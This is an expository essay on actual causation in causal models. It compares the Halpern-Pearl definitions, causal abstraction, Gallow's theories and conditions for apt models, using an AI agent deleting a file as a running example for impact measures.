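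Halpern and Hitchcock apply the same rule to the broken bottle, where it favours separate variables for the two rocks' hits. Suppose a modeller replaces these with one variable, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. Then the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw in any contingency. They object that these values do not exclude each other, since both rocks could hit, or neither.

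Besides whether the values exclude each other, it matters whether each track has its own variable. If we gave T a third value, "neither", for a train that stops before the junction, flipping the switch would still not be a cause. It counts as a cause in the two-track model because we can freeze the fact that there is no train on the left-hand track while changing the situation on the right-hand track. We can't do this when a single variable describes both tracks.

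The file has the same structure. If the job is part of the context, the equations of the five-variable model reduce to

AR = A, SR = ¬AR, G = AR ∨ SR,

which has the same form as the two-track model. Most people would probably say that the agent caused the loss, but few would say that the engineer caused the arrival. No definition that uses only the equations and the context can agree with both judgments if we model both cases this way.

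### How fine is fine enough?

Whether a variable is too coarse depends partly on the other variables in the model. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he gives it a solid push. A variable with two values, solid push or not, is enough to explain whether the door opens. But if the house also has an alarm that goes off at any push, the modeller needs three values: no push, a normal push and a solid push. With only two, "not a solid push" covers both a normal push, which sets off the alarm, and no push, which doesn't, so the modeller can't write an equation for the alarm. Likewise, if a model of the drive includes a variable for whether a user can open the file at three o'clock, G is too coarse, because G = 1 covers both a file that vanished at noon, which the user can't open, and one that will vanish at five, which the user can.

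The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. The proportional cause is that the thing was red. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson thing, and "it was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a green one.

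The HP definition does not require proportionality. Suppose A has three values, one for each of two commands the agent could use to delete the file and one for no deletion. The but-for test is met if at least one other value of A would have prevented the outcome, and "no deletion" would have. "The agent used the first command" is therefore a cause of the file's vanishing at noon, although the second command would have had the same effect. Proportionality would instead favour "the agent deleted the file". For the outcome "gone by evening", the proportional cause seems to be that the agent or the job was going to delete the file, but the HP definition does not allow "this or that" as a cause.

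Too much detail in the outcome is a more serious problem. If H records the time to the microsecond, anything that affected the timing of the agent's command is a but-for cause of the file vanishing at that moment. This includes a backup program that briefly kept the disk busy and a colleague whose message the agent read first. If the outcome is the complete state of the drive, including its logs, almost every earlier event that left a trace there is a cause of it. Even an agent that only opened a file would be a cause if the drive records when files were last opened. A penalty for everything the agent caused would then apply to nearly all its actions, which coarse-grained impact measures are meant to prevent. Proportionality can limit the detail in a cause only after someone has chosen the outcome.

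### When is a coarse model faithful to a detailed one?

The theory of causal abstraction relates models of the same system at different levels of detail. It uses a map τ, which takes each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one, and a map ω, which does the same for interventions. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, restate the condition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. If ι is an intervention on the detailed model, then

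τ(result of ι in the detailed model) = result of ω(ι) in the coarse model.

Intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening. When the exogenous variables are uncertain, the two results must have the same probability distribution. This condition has to hold only for a stated set of interventions on the detailed model, which need not include every possible one.

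Rubenstein and colleagues assumed one fixed distribution over the exogenous variables, but Beckers and Halpern require agreement for every distribution, so their condition depends only on the equations. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), they define constructive abstraction, which they expect to be the most useful kind in practice. It sorts the detailed variables into groups and turns each group into one coarse variable. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) describes a common case in which researchers merge small variations in a treatment into one value.

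Replacing H with G satisfies the condition. Each setting of A and S gives the same value of G whether we work out H and then coarsen it or use G = A ∨ S. But the condition fails if both models include the user at three o'clock, because setting H to noon and setting H to five both correspond to setting G to 1, yet affect the user differently. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) distinguishes this condition, which allows values to be merged only if they have the same effect on downstream variables, from another that allows values to be merged only if upstream variables affect them in the same way.

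A coarse model can reproduce observational data and still wrongly predict the effects of interventions. In an example from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), researchers merge two doses of a drug into one treatment variable and leave out the patients' wealth.

Sometimes a coarse model does not even have a fixed causal direction. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers four variables, where X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂, and takes the averages

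X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2.

Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ finds that changing the average X̄ changes the average Ȳ, but not the reverse. Someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ finds the opposite. Two agents with different permissions on the same system could therefore disagree about which average affects the other, and each would be right about the actions available to it.

### A valid abstraction can change the HP verdicts

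Even if a coarse model predicts the result of every intervention it can represent, it may give a different answer about actual causes. Take the five-variable model of the file and merge AR and SR into a single variable Q, whose value is the pair (AR, SR). The equations are now

Q = (A, S ∧ ¬A), G = 0 if Q = (0, 0), and G = 1 otherwise.

This is a constructive abstraction. It loses no information about what happened, because each value of Q corresponds to exactly one setting of AR and SR. If an intervention sets both AR and SR, or neither, then intervening before abstracting gives the same result as abstracting first. An intervention that sets SR alone has no counterpart in the coarse model.

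| Model | Agent, updated HP | Job, updated HP | Agent, modified HP | Job, modified HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR and SR separate | cause | no | cause | no |
| AR and SR merged into Q | cause | cause | part of a cause | part of a cause |

Under the modified definition, we can no longer freeze SR at 0 while AR changes with A. If we freeze Q at its actual value of (1, 0), AR stays at 1 and the file is gone whatever the value of A. If we leave Q free, the job removes the file when the agent doesn't. So the agent's deletion is a cause only in combination with the job.

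Under the updated definition, the job becomes a cause again. The loss of the file depends on S under the contingency A = 0. In the detailed model, clause (b) failed for this contingency because returning SR to 0 while AR was also 0 left the file in place. In the coarser model, returning Q to its actual value also returns AR to 1, so the file is gone and clause (b) holds.

Requiring that intervening and abstracting agree therefore preserves predictions about interventions, but not HP verdicts. Those verdicts depend on which facts we can hold fixed separately, and merging two variables removes some of these options.

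### Merging values that have different effects

Many useful coarse models break the rule that merged values must have the same effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which combines one kind that raises the rate of heart disease with another that lowers it. They point out that dimensionality reduction, which compresses data into fewer variables, breaks the rule whenever the discarded information affects downstream variables. The rule is also hard to check when nobody knows the true model.

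Their main example has two insurance companies and three plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but only 0.1 under plan 2. Since plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, an analyst merges the first two into a single value, "cheap". The effect of choosing a cheap plan is then ambiguous, because the probability of success could be 0.9 or 0.1.

Xia and Bareinboim propose projected abstractions, which treat "cheap" as a probability distribution over the plans it covers and move the lost detail into the exogenous part of the model. In their example, four in five of the first company's cheap plans are plan 1, while four in five of the second company's are plan 2. With those proportions, a claim under a cheap plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. Xia and Bareinboim also give a graphical test for whether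 limited data can answer such coarse questions, and report experiments with images.

This solves a prediction problem, but it is less helpful for judging a single event. A customer's claim may have failed because the customer had plan 2. In the coarse model, which plan the customer had is exogenous, so it cannot count as a cause. Similarly, a world model that merges noon and five could estimate how often users find their files missing in the afternoon, but it could not attribute one user's missing file to the agent's early deletion.

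### Causes that survive from coarse to detailed models

One probabilistic definition of actual cause comes with a guarantee in one direction. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) look for the causes of failures in systems with random noise. Their detailed model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to another. They use the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn's extension of Halpern and Pearl's definition. Roughly, a cause must make the outcome more probable than it is in any alternative situation that lacks the cause but matches the actual one on a chosen set of contingency variables.

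Searching a large chain for causes is slow, so they first merge states that agree on a few chosen properties, such as whether a car's speed is above some threshold. The states in a merged group may have different probabilities of leading to failure, so the coarse model gives a range instead of a single number. A candidate counts as a cause in the coarse model only if

minimum probability of the outcome with the cause > maximum probability of the outcome without it.

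A candidate that passes this worst-case test also passes in the detailed model, because the actual probabilities there lie within those ranges. This is the basis of their theorem that any cause the method finds in the coarse model is also a cause in the detailed one.

The theorem applies only to finite chains without loops. The merging must also preserve agreement on the contingency variables, or the search must divide the chain into parts where those variables follow the same pattern of values on every path. The modeller should also not merge states where the outcome holds with states where it doesn't, because the probability of reaching the outcome then becomes unclear.

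The reverse does not hold, so a coarse model that shows no cause may just be too coarse. The paper illustrates this with a car that fails to climb out of a valley. In the first coarse model, the best candidate cause is a group of three original states. The effect has a minimum probability of 0.1 with this candidate and a maximum of 0.15 without it, so the candidate fails the test. Splitting the group into its original states reveals a cause, for which the corresponding probabilities are 0.345 and 0.15. Merging states and then splitting them can be much faster than searching the original model directly. For a simulated F-16 autopilot with 13,842 states, the faster of two splitting rules took 396 seconds, compared with 9,582 for a direct search. On some small models, however, merging and splitting took longer.

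The guarantee does not extend to the HP definition. When we merged AR and SR, the job was a cause under the updated definition in the coarse model but not in the detailed one. The probabilistic definition does not settle the file case either. If the job is certain to run and there are no contingency variables, the file is gone by evening with probability 1 even without the agent. The agent's deletion cannot raise that probability, so it is not a cause of the file being gone by evening at any level of detail. The deletion is a cause of the file vanishing at noon, because that has probability 0 without the deletion.

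### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of one variable on another is how much the second changes when we intervene on the first and let everything else respond. Part of this effect may pass through mediators, which are variables that lie between the two. We can measure the direct effect by holding all the mediators constant (Pearl, 2013, *Direct and Indirect Effects*).

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the division between direct and indirect effects depends on how detailed the causal model is. Its example is a classifier that judges from a photograph whether a person is young. If the person's age is the only concept in the causal model, its whole effect on the classifier is direct. If the causal model also includes grey hair and glasses, part of the effect is indirect. If it includes every visible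 feature that changes with age, the direct effect is zero. The total effect is the same in all three causal models.

In another of their examples, a classifier judges whether people are attractive. For young women without makeup whom it had classified as unattractive, the estimated probability that adding makeup would change the result was 0.410. Ignoring the effect of makeup on how the nose and eyebrows look reduced the estimate to 0.353. Bjøru and colleagues conclude that the total effect is the more consistent measure. But this holds only if the cause and outcome stay at the same level of detail. In the insurance example, even the total effect of a cheap plan was ambiguous.

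The but-for test measures only total effects, so it gave the same answer in both railway models. In the file case, the agent's total effect on whether the file is gone by evening is zero, because the job would have removed it anyway. In the five-variable model, the agent's deletion acts along two paths that cancel out. Through AR, it removes the file, and through SR, it prevents the job from removing it. Freezing SR at 0 blocks the second path and leaves the first open, which is impossible when both paths run through Q.

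## Which definitions give verdicts that survive a change of variables?

Merging AR and SR turned the job back into a cause, although the merged model was a faithful abstraction of the detailed one. One response is to keep both models and look for a definition of causation that gives the same verdict in each. Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018), the draft of an article published in 2021, starts from a principle called Model Invariance: if two correct models both contain the variables C and E, then C = c caused E = e in one of them if and only if it did in the other.

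A correct model describes truly how its variables determine one another, but it can leave things out. If there is oxygen in the room, a model in which a match lights whenever someone strikes it is correct, and so is a longer model with a variable for the oxygen. Gallow turns this idea into two rules for removing variables:

- Exogenous Reduction: a correct model stays correct if we remove an inessential exogenous variable and write its actual value wherever it appeared.
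- Endogenous Reduction: a correct model stays correct if we remove an inessential endogenous variable and write the right-hand side of its equation wherever it appeared.

A variable is inessential only if, without it, every remaining equation can still produce each value of the variable that the equation determines. In a room without oxygen, for instance, removing the oxygen variable would leave an equation under which the match never lights, so striking it would wrongly seem irrelevant. An inessential endogenous variable must also be interpolated, meaning that it has one parent (a variable in its equation) and at most one child, and that the parent does not appear in the child's equation.

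### A small model that the older definitions fail

Gallow lets exogenous variables be causes, so A and S need no equations here. Suppose the job skips any file for which the agent has issued a delete command, instead of checking whether the file is still there. Then

AR = A, SR = S ∧ ¬A, G = AR ∨ SR.

All versions of the HP definition count the agent's deletion as a cause, because the loss depends on it when SR is held at 0. Hitchcock's 2001 account gives the same verdict, since it also holds fixed the variables that lie off the route from cause to outcome.

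Now remove S, whose actual value is 1. The job's equation becomes SR = ¬A, which makes SR an interpolated variable between A and G. If we remove it too, we get

AR = A, G = AR ∨ ¬A.

Both steps obey Gallow's rules. But if A is 0 in this model, G is 1 whatever the value of AR, so no contingency makes the loss depend on the agent. The agent's deletion is no longer a cause under the HP definition or Hitchcock's account. Anyone who keeps either of them must therefore reject Model Invariance or one of the two rules. (Halpern's modified definition respects half of the principle, since single causes survive in every conservative extension.)

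The reduced model also shows why an invariant theory needs more than equations. A boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it and jumps out of the way. He survives if no boulder comes loose or if he jumps. If A is the boulder's coming loose, AR the jump and G the hiker's survival, the equations are the same as those of the reduced file model. Yet the boulder did not cause him to survive. To count the agent as a cause but not the boulder, a theory must use information that the equations lack.

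### Default and deviant values

Gallow supplies this information by marking values as default or deviant. A default value represents a state that persists if nothing disturbs it, such as a file sitting on a drive, and a deviant value represents a departure from that state. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering ranks whole situations, whereas Gallow's labels apply to one variable at a time. Philosophers dispute how to assign the labels, but in the file case it seems natural to treat deleting, removing and being gone as deviant.

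The theory starts from Lewis's chains of dependence. In the file example, such a chain broke at its last link, but Gallow tests that link locally, using only G's equation. With SR left at its actual value of 0, setting AR to 0 saves the file, so G = 1 locally depends on AR = 1. The test holds SR fixed even though SR would have changed as well.

Chains of this kind produce too many causes. Suppose a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The chain makes the bite a cause of the taxi stopping, even though the bite explains why he used his left hand rather than his right, and the taxi stopped because he waved rather than stood still. Gallow therefore requires each link to use the same contrasts as the links next to it.

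The boulder's chain passes that test, so he adds that the cause and the outcome must both be deviant. Survival is a default state, so the boulder doesn't count as its cause. His last condition applies when a side path leaves the chain at one variable (the departure variable) and rejoins it at another (the return variable). Both variables must then be deviant too, because a cause can contribute something along the chain and cancel it along the side path.

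The published version, Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, describes a cause as something that transmits deviant behaviour to its effect. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, restate its definition, which replaces chains with networks so that several events can act together. A network of arrows from one or more events to an outcome is causal if we can assign contrast values to its variables such that

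(a) the outcome's contrast differs from its actual value;

(b) the value of each variable after the starting ones, rather than its contrast, locally depends on the values of its parents in the network, rather than on theirs;

(c) every departure and return variable has a value more deviant than its contrast.

The starting events cause the outcome if the network contains no smaller causal network and if the starting events and the outcome are each more deviant than their contrasts.

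In the original five-variable model of the file, where SR = S ∧ ¬AR, the network A → AR → G meets these conditions. AR also affects G through SR, so AR is a departure variable and G is a return variable, and both are deviant. The agent's deletion is therefore a cause, but the job is not, because AR = 1 keeps SR at 0 whether or not the job is due. The network also meets the conditions in the reduced model, which omits S and SR, because the loss locally depends on AR with A at 1. The agent therefore remains a cause in that model.

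### What the invariance does not cover

The removal rules cannot reduce the five-variable model to the three-variable one, because SR has two parents and so is not interpolated. Gallow discusses the same step in a parallel case and concludes that the smaller model is incorrect. He argues that it treats the two candidates alike when only one is a cause, and that it wrongly gives them separate paths to the outcome. By this reasoning, G = A ∨ S was never a correct model of the drive. He may be right about the paths. But his first argument assumes we already know which candidate is a cause, so it doesn't help a designer who needs the model to find that out.

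The model with N, where N = A ∧ ¬S and G = S ∨ N, raises the same difficulty. The agent's deletion is not a cause in this model on Gallow's theory, because N is 0 whatever the agent does. Model Invariance then implies that this model and the one with AR and SR cannot both be correct, but it doesn't determine which to reject.

Andreas and Günther, who defend a rival theory, also object to the role of deviant values. In their example, a driver, Paula, finds a tunnel closed and crosses the mountains by an older road over a pass. If the closure is deviant, Gallow's theory implies that it caused her to cross the mountains, though she would have crossed them anyway. If it is not deviant, the theory implies that it did not even cause her to take the pass.

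Gallow's theory also implies that default states cannot be effects. If an agent blocks a backup, for example, the absence of a copy is a default state, so the agent did not cause it. This would be a serious gap in an impact measure. Gallow offers variants that drop the requirement that causes be deviant, that effects be deviant, or both, and another that also counts every but-for cause. Andreas and Günther prefer to drop the requirement for effects only, which means the agent did cause the missing copy. They object, however, that causation is then no longer the transmission of deviance, the idea that motivated the theory.

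### Tracing a process forward

Gallow later gave up full invariance because of two stories about Muppets in *How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow 2022). In one, Fozzie Bear and Crazy Harry each have a switch. If the switches line up, the two of them win a million dollars, and if not, the money burns. The switches start out of line. Fozzie flips his, but Harry wants an explosion, so he flips his too, and the money burns. Fozzie's flip does not seem to have caused the money to burn.

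In the other story, Kermit and Miss Piggy can each activate a bomb, and the money burns if exactly one bomb is active. Kermit activates his, so Miss Piggy does nothing. She would have activated hers if he hadn't. Here Kermit does seem to have caused the money to burn.

For Kermit's story, let F = 1 if he flips his switch, H = 1 if his bomb is active, P = 1 if Miss Piggy's is, and I = 1 if the money burns. Then H = F, P = ¬F, and I = 1 if exactly one of H and P is 1. If we remove P, which is interpolated, I = 1 exactly when F = H. This is the model for Fozzie and Harry, with H now standing for Harry's flip. The default and deviant values match as well, so an invariant theory must treat Fozzie and Kermit alike. Gallow considers whether their different intentions mislead us, but his judgments stay the same when he changes the intentions. He concludes that the principle is too strong.

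His new theory works forward from a candidate cause. A consequence, in his sense, is a variable's taking its actual value rather than some contrast, and it is deviant if the contrast is more default. The tracing follows four rules:

1. Decide about variables in order, parents before children.
2. To see whether a variable joins the process, set all its parents that are already in the process to their contrasts, and leave its other parents at their actual values. It can join only if its value changes.
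3. Include every deviant consequence that can join. Default ones are optional.
4. After including a default consequence, include everything that follows from it until the branches come together again in a single consequence.

If a process with no unnecessary parts leads from an event to an outcome, the event is a cause.

In the five-variable file model, we start with the agent's deletion. AR = 1 is deviant, so we must include it. SR = 0 is a default consequence because the job removes nothing, so we may leave it out. If we then set AR to 0 and keep SR at 0, the file survives, so the agent's deletion is a cause. A process that starts from the job ends immediately because SR does not change.

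The reduced model gives a different answer. A and AR are now both parents of G and both in the process. Setting both to 0 gives G = 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so the agent's deletion is not a cause. Removing SR also removed the default consequence that we could leave out. The drawback of separating Fozzie from Kermit is that a model with too few variables can miss a cause.

Gallow proves that adding an interpolated variable or a variable without parents never turns a cause into a non-cause. The theory can still retract a claim when we add some kinds of variable, although the paper's summary states that it never does. In the two-track railway model, where R = F, L = ¬F and D = L ∨ R, flipping the switch is deviant, as Gallow assumes for Fozzie, and so is the train's presence on the right-hand track. Its absence from the left-hand track is a default consequence, so we may leave it out. Setting R to 0 then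 stops the train, so the theory counts the flip as a cause of its arrival.

We can now add a variable P for the position of the switch, with P = F, R = P and L = ¬P. Neither position is more default than the other, so P is a default consequence. If we include P, rule 4 requires us to include both tracks, and the train arrives whichever way the switch points. If we leave P out, the process stops there. Either way, the flip is no longer a cause. P has two children, so it is not interpolated and Gallow's proof does not apply. Most people would give this new verdict, but reaching it required a variable for the switch's position in addition to the one for the flip.

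### A cause in some model, or in all of them

Another approach keeps a definition such as HP but applies it to a whole set of models. Gallow considers two rules: we could call an event a cause if it counts as one in at least one suitable model, or only if it does in all of them. Under the "some" rule, one model is enough to show that an event was a cause, but to show that it was not, we would have to check every suitable model. The "all" rule has the opposite problem.

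Suppose the three models of the file are all suitable. Under the updated HP definition, the verdicts are as follows.

| Model | Agent | Job |
|---|---|---|
| A, S and G | cause | cause |
| With AR and SR added | cause | no |
| With N added | no | cause |
| Cause in some model | yes | yes |
| Cause in all models | no | no |

The "some" rule gives the same answer as the updated definition gave for the three-variable model, and the "all" rule gives the same answer as the but-for test. Neither rule distinguishes the agent from the job. To single out the agent, the "all" rule must exclude the model with N, and the "some" rule must exclude both that model and the three-variable one. The verdict then depends on which models count as suitable. Halpern's infinite sequence is a worse problem for the "all" rule, because if every model in it is suitable, the deletion is never a cause, no matter how many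 of the models make it one.

Treating some models as equivalent might shorten the search. Sander Beckers has proposed a notion of equivalence for models that do not share all their variables. Roughly, equivalent models must agree on which of their common variables are causal ancestors of which, and on which values of those variables are sufficient for which. A conservative extension keeps all the old variables and every relation among them. Beckers's notion allows each model to have variables that the other lacks, so we can apply it directly to the model with AR and SR and the model with N, neither of which extends the other.

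However, this kind of equivalence is a relation between models, not a definition of actual cause. Showing that a given definition identifies the same causes in equivalent models would take a separate argument. The HP definition can give different verdicts even for a model and its conservative extension.

### Replacing the model with a language

Halpern and Pass restate the modified HP definition so that it doesn't depend on causal models. Their version applies to any framework for evaluating claims about what would have happened, including Lewis's, which uses the possible situations closest to the actual one. It also allows causes that the HP definition excludes, such as disjunctions ("this or that") and facts about what someone believes. The test is still whether A is a but-for cause of B given some further fact, but that fact is now a true statement C.

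The definition doesn't specify which statements may serve as C. Halpern and Pass prove that if C can only be a conjunction of statements that each give a variable's value, the new definition agrees with the modified HP definition in causal models. If other kinds of statements are allowed too, the verdicts can change. In the five-variable file model, for example, the statement "AR = 0 or SR = 0" is true because SR = 0. If that statement can serve as C, we may suppose that the job was not due and keep the statement true by setting both AR and SR to 0. The file then survives, so the job is a cause. Halpern and Pass give the corresponding result for Billy's throw.

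If any "or" statement can serve as C, the definition counts everything that happened as a cause. Suppose a colleague sent a message at eleven. Then the statement "the colleague sent the message or the file is still there" is true. If the colleague had not sent the message and the statement had still been true, the file would still be there, so the definition counts the message as a cause of the loss. Halpern and Pass accept that the definition is trivial in this case and restrict the language to avoid the problem.

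But too narrow a language can also give odd results. In an example from Halpern and Pass, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused with a secret 100-digit code. Under the HP definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because entering the right code would have prevented it. If C cannot contain "or", the verdict under the new definition depends on what Bob would have entered in the closest situation where he stayed. If he did not know the code, running away was not a cause, which seems more reasonable. With a one-digit code, however, Halpern and Pass think that the HP definition arguably gives the better answer.

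The verdicts therefore still depend on the representation. A language with only A, S and G cannot express the fact that the job removed nothing, so we cannot use that fact as C. In Lewis's framework, the verdict also depends on which situations count as closest. Suppose one administrator set up both the agent and the job, and in the closest situation where the job was not due, she set up neither. The file would then have survived, so the job is a cause even under the but-for test. We can avoid this verdict by adding the actual context to C, but only if the language can describe that context.

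## What makes a causal model fit for judging causation?

If verdicts about causation depend on the model, one response is to accept only some models. Philosophers call a model apt if it is suitable for judging what caused what in a given situation. Equations alone cannot be apt, because they mean nothing until someone states what their variables stand for. McDonald therefore treats aptness as a relation between a model, an interpretation and a situation, and as dependent on the purpose of the inquiry.

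### Different stories, one model

A model can be correct about everything it represents and still give the wrong causes. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* shows this with two stories. In Overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a window at the same instant. Bogus Prevention is the story of the assassin who holds back the poison, but in this version the bodyguard puts an antidote in the king's coffee every morning.

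Both stories fit the equation Z = X ∨ Y, with X = Y = 1:

| Value | Overdetermination | Bogus Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Suzy throws | the assassin puts in no poison |
| X = 0 | Suzy does not throw | the assassin puts in poison |
| Y = 1 | Billy throws | the bodyguard puts in the antidote |
| Y = 0 | Billy does not throw | the bodyguard puts in no antidote |
| Z = 1 | the window shatters | the king survives |
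| Z = 0 | the window stays whole | the king dies |

Under both interpretations, the values match what happened and the equation correctly describes what would have happened otherwise. The window stays whole only if neither child throws, and the king dies only if there is poison and no antidote. Yet it seems natural to call Billy's throw a cause of the shattering and wrong to call the antidote a cause of the king's survival, though McDonald grants that intuitions about ties like the window case are less vivid.

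The model represents both events as Y = 1. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values therefore has the same input in both stories, so it must give the same output and be wrong about one of them. With an "or" equation, the but-for test counts neither event as a cause, and the updated HP definition counts both. Philosophers call this the problem of structural isomorphs, which are different situations that share one model.

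The deleted file fits the same equation, with the agent's deletion as X and the job as Y, but most people would probably count only X as a cause. Either some of these judgments are mistaken, or we need more than an accurate model and a definition of causation.

### The conditions that everyone accepts

An accurate causal model assigns its variables their actual values, and its equations are true of the situation. McDonald reports that everyone who uses causal models to analyse causation requires them to be accurate, though some philosophers of science argue that idealised models can be more useful than accurate ones.

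A poor choice of variables can make an accurate causal model impossible. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a careless camper will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire. If a single variable records whether there is no fire, a fire in May or a fire in June, the trip depends on that variable and the variable depends on the trip. The equations also wrongly imply that someone could make him go camping by starting a fire in June. Using separate variables for the two months solves both problems.

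The same mistake is easy to make with the file. Since the job removes the file only if it is still there, one might write SR = S ∧ ¬G and G = A ∨ SR. But if the agent does nothing and the job is due, these equations become SR = ¬G and G = SR, which have no solution. The five-variable model avoids the problem because AR describes what happened to the file before five.

Three further conditions concern the variables and their values. First, the values of one variable must logically exclude each other. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes an assassin who poisons a drink and a backup who would have done so if she had not. It is logically possible for both to poison the drink, but the first poisoning prevents the second. A single variable that is 1 if the assassin poisons the drink and 0 if the backup does would hide that causal relation.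 A variable that is 1 if the agent removes the file and 0 if the job does would have the same fault.

Second, a variable's values must be exhaustive, covering every way the event could have gone. Halpern and Hitchcock consider soldiers who obey the highest-ranking officer. A sergeant and a major both order them to march. If each officer's variable has only the values "march" and "no order", the model cannot represent the major's order prevailing over a conflicting order from the sergeant. Each variable needs a third value for some other order. Similarly, if the agent could have moved the file to an archive, A needs a value for that. It is unclear how wide a range of possibilities the values must cover. McDonald asks whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper must cover the whole visible spectrum or only the colours that peppers have.

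The values a variable can take also limit which causes a model can represent. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a man named Jones who dies just before his eightieth birthday. A variable for whether he died then or lived on has no value if he was never born, so his birth cannot be a cause of his death in a model that includes that variable. G likewise has a value only if the file existed, so the person who created the file does not count as a cause of its loss.

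Third, different variables must represent distinct events. If Martha says "hello" loudly, her saying "hello" isn't a cause of her saying it loudly, although she couldn't have said it loudly without saying it. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a model with a variable for each would allow a meaningless intervention, in which Martha says "hello" loudly without saying "hello".

This condition rules out a model of the file's deletion that the HP definitions allow. Adding N, which is 1 if the agent deletes a file that no job was due to delete, made the job a cause and the agent not. But N = 1 means that A = 1 and S = 0, so setting N to 1 and A to 0 would require the agent to both delete the file and not delete it. N is therefore not distinct from A and S, and a model with all three is not apt. SR meets the condition as long as it stands for the job's actual removal of the file, which a lock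 on the file could prevent.

### Disputed conditions

Independent manipulability requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible. Causal models let us set variables in any combination, so this is a useful check, and it catches cases like Martha's. McDonald notes that independent manipulability seems to follow from distinctness, provided "possible" means the same in both conditions.

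Applying the condition still requires a judgment about what is possible. A single train cannot be on both tracks at once, so Halpern and Hitchcock suggest replacing the variables for whether the train is on each track with variables for whether each track is blocked. Flipping the switch then counts as a cause of the train's arrival under the contingency that the other track is blocked, and they rely on normality to remove that verdict. In the file example, AR and SR can both be 1 only if someone restores the file between noon and five. If the background assumptions rule that out, the two variables fail the condition.

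Another proposal is that a model should represent only serious possibilities. In McDonald's example, a plant dies because nobody watered it. It would have lived if the Queen had watered it, but few people would call her failure a cause. If her watering it isn't a serious possibility, an apt model won't include it. But it is hard to say what makes a possibility serious. If the answer depends on human interests, then so does actual causation, a conclusion many philosophers want to avoid.

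Halpern and Hitchcock treat a similar case by ranking possibilities, without excluding any from the model. A hospital has 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to treat Billy but forgets. Any of the other 99 could also have treated him. Situations get a higher rank the less normal they are:

| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
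| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned and another treats him | 3 |

The actual situation has rank 2. A witness in which the assigned doctor treats Billy counts because its rank is lower, at 1, while a witness in which another doctor treats him is excluded because its rank is higher, at 3. So only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause of Billy's continued illness.

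Some philosophers require variables to stand for intrinsic properties, meaning properties a thing has regardless of what the rest of the world is like. McDonald observes that without this rule, one could define a variable for her own property of "being such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 B.C.", and that property would count as a cause of Plato's grief. But the rule excludes too much. If Socrates's wife Xanthippe cared more about being married than about Socrates, then becoming a widow made her sad, even though being a widow is not an intrinsic property.

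Weaker rules would ban only purely extrinsic properties, or only properties too gerrymandered to count as natural. These rules are more plausible but vaguer. Even they need care in an impact measure, since whether a file is missing when somebody needs it depends partly on that person.

Stability requires that adding or removing variables not change the verdict. Halpern's infinite sequence showed that the updated HP definition does not guarantee this. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that if the verdict stops changing after some model in a sequence, there is strong reason to accept that model. McDonald reports that few philosophers think stability is an independent condition, and that most expect it to follow from something else. Stability also matters less to those who say that an event is a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model, because they expect verdicts to differ between models.

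Halpern and Hitchcock also have the intuition that adding variables changes a model's verdicts only if it changes the pattern of causal paths. In the forest fire, where lightning and a match each suffice, a variable for a small brush fire lies along an existing path and creates no new one. In the bottle case, the variables for the two hits add a third path, by which Suzy's throw prevents Billy's rock from hitting.

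### Adding default values

The usual response to structural isomorphs is to keep the simple model and add information about which values are default or normal. McDonald lists Hall, Menzies, Halpern and Hitchcock among those who take this approach.

Hitchcock uses default values in the same sense as Gallow. The causal network from a candidate cause to an outcome consists of those two variables and every variable on a path between them. The network is self-contained if, whenever all of a variable's parents in the network take default values, the variable does too. Parents outside the network keep their actual values. Hitchcock proposes that people's judgments of causation follow the but-for test when the network is self-contained. If it is not self-contained and the outcome does not depend on the candidate, we need some other theory.

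Hitchcock's rule treats the two stories differently. If the bodyguard gives no antidote, the king still survives, because there is no poison. Giving no antidote and surviving are both defaults, so the network is self-contained. Since survival does not depend on the antidote, the antidote is not a cause under the rule. If Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock still shatters the window, and a shattered window is not a default. This network is therefore not self-contained, so the rule does not exclude Billy's throw as a cause.

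The rule doesn't settle what caused the file's loss. If the agent takes its default and leaves the file alone, the job still removes it, so the network from the agent to the loss is not self-contained. The network from the job to the loss isn't self-contained either, because the agent removes the file even if the job is not due. Adding AR and SR doesn't change either result, so a designer can't use the rule to decide whether to count the loss against the agent.

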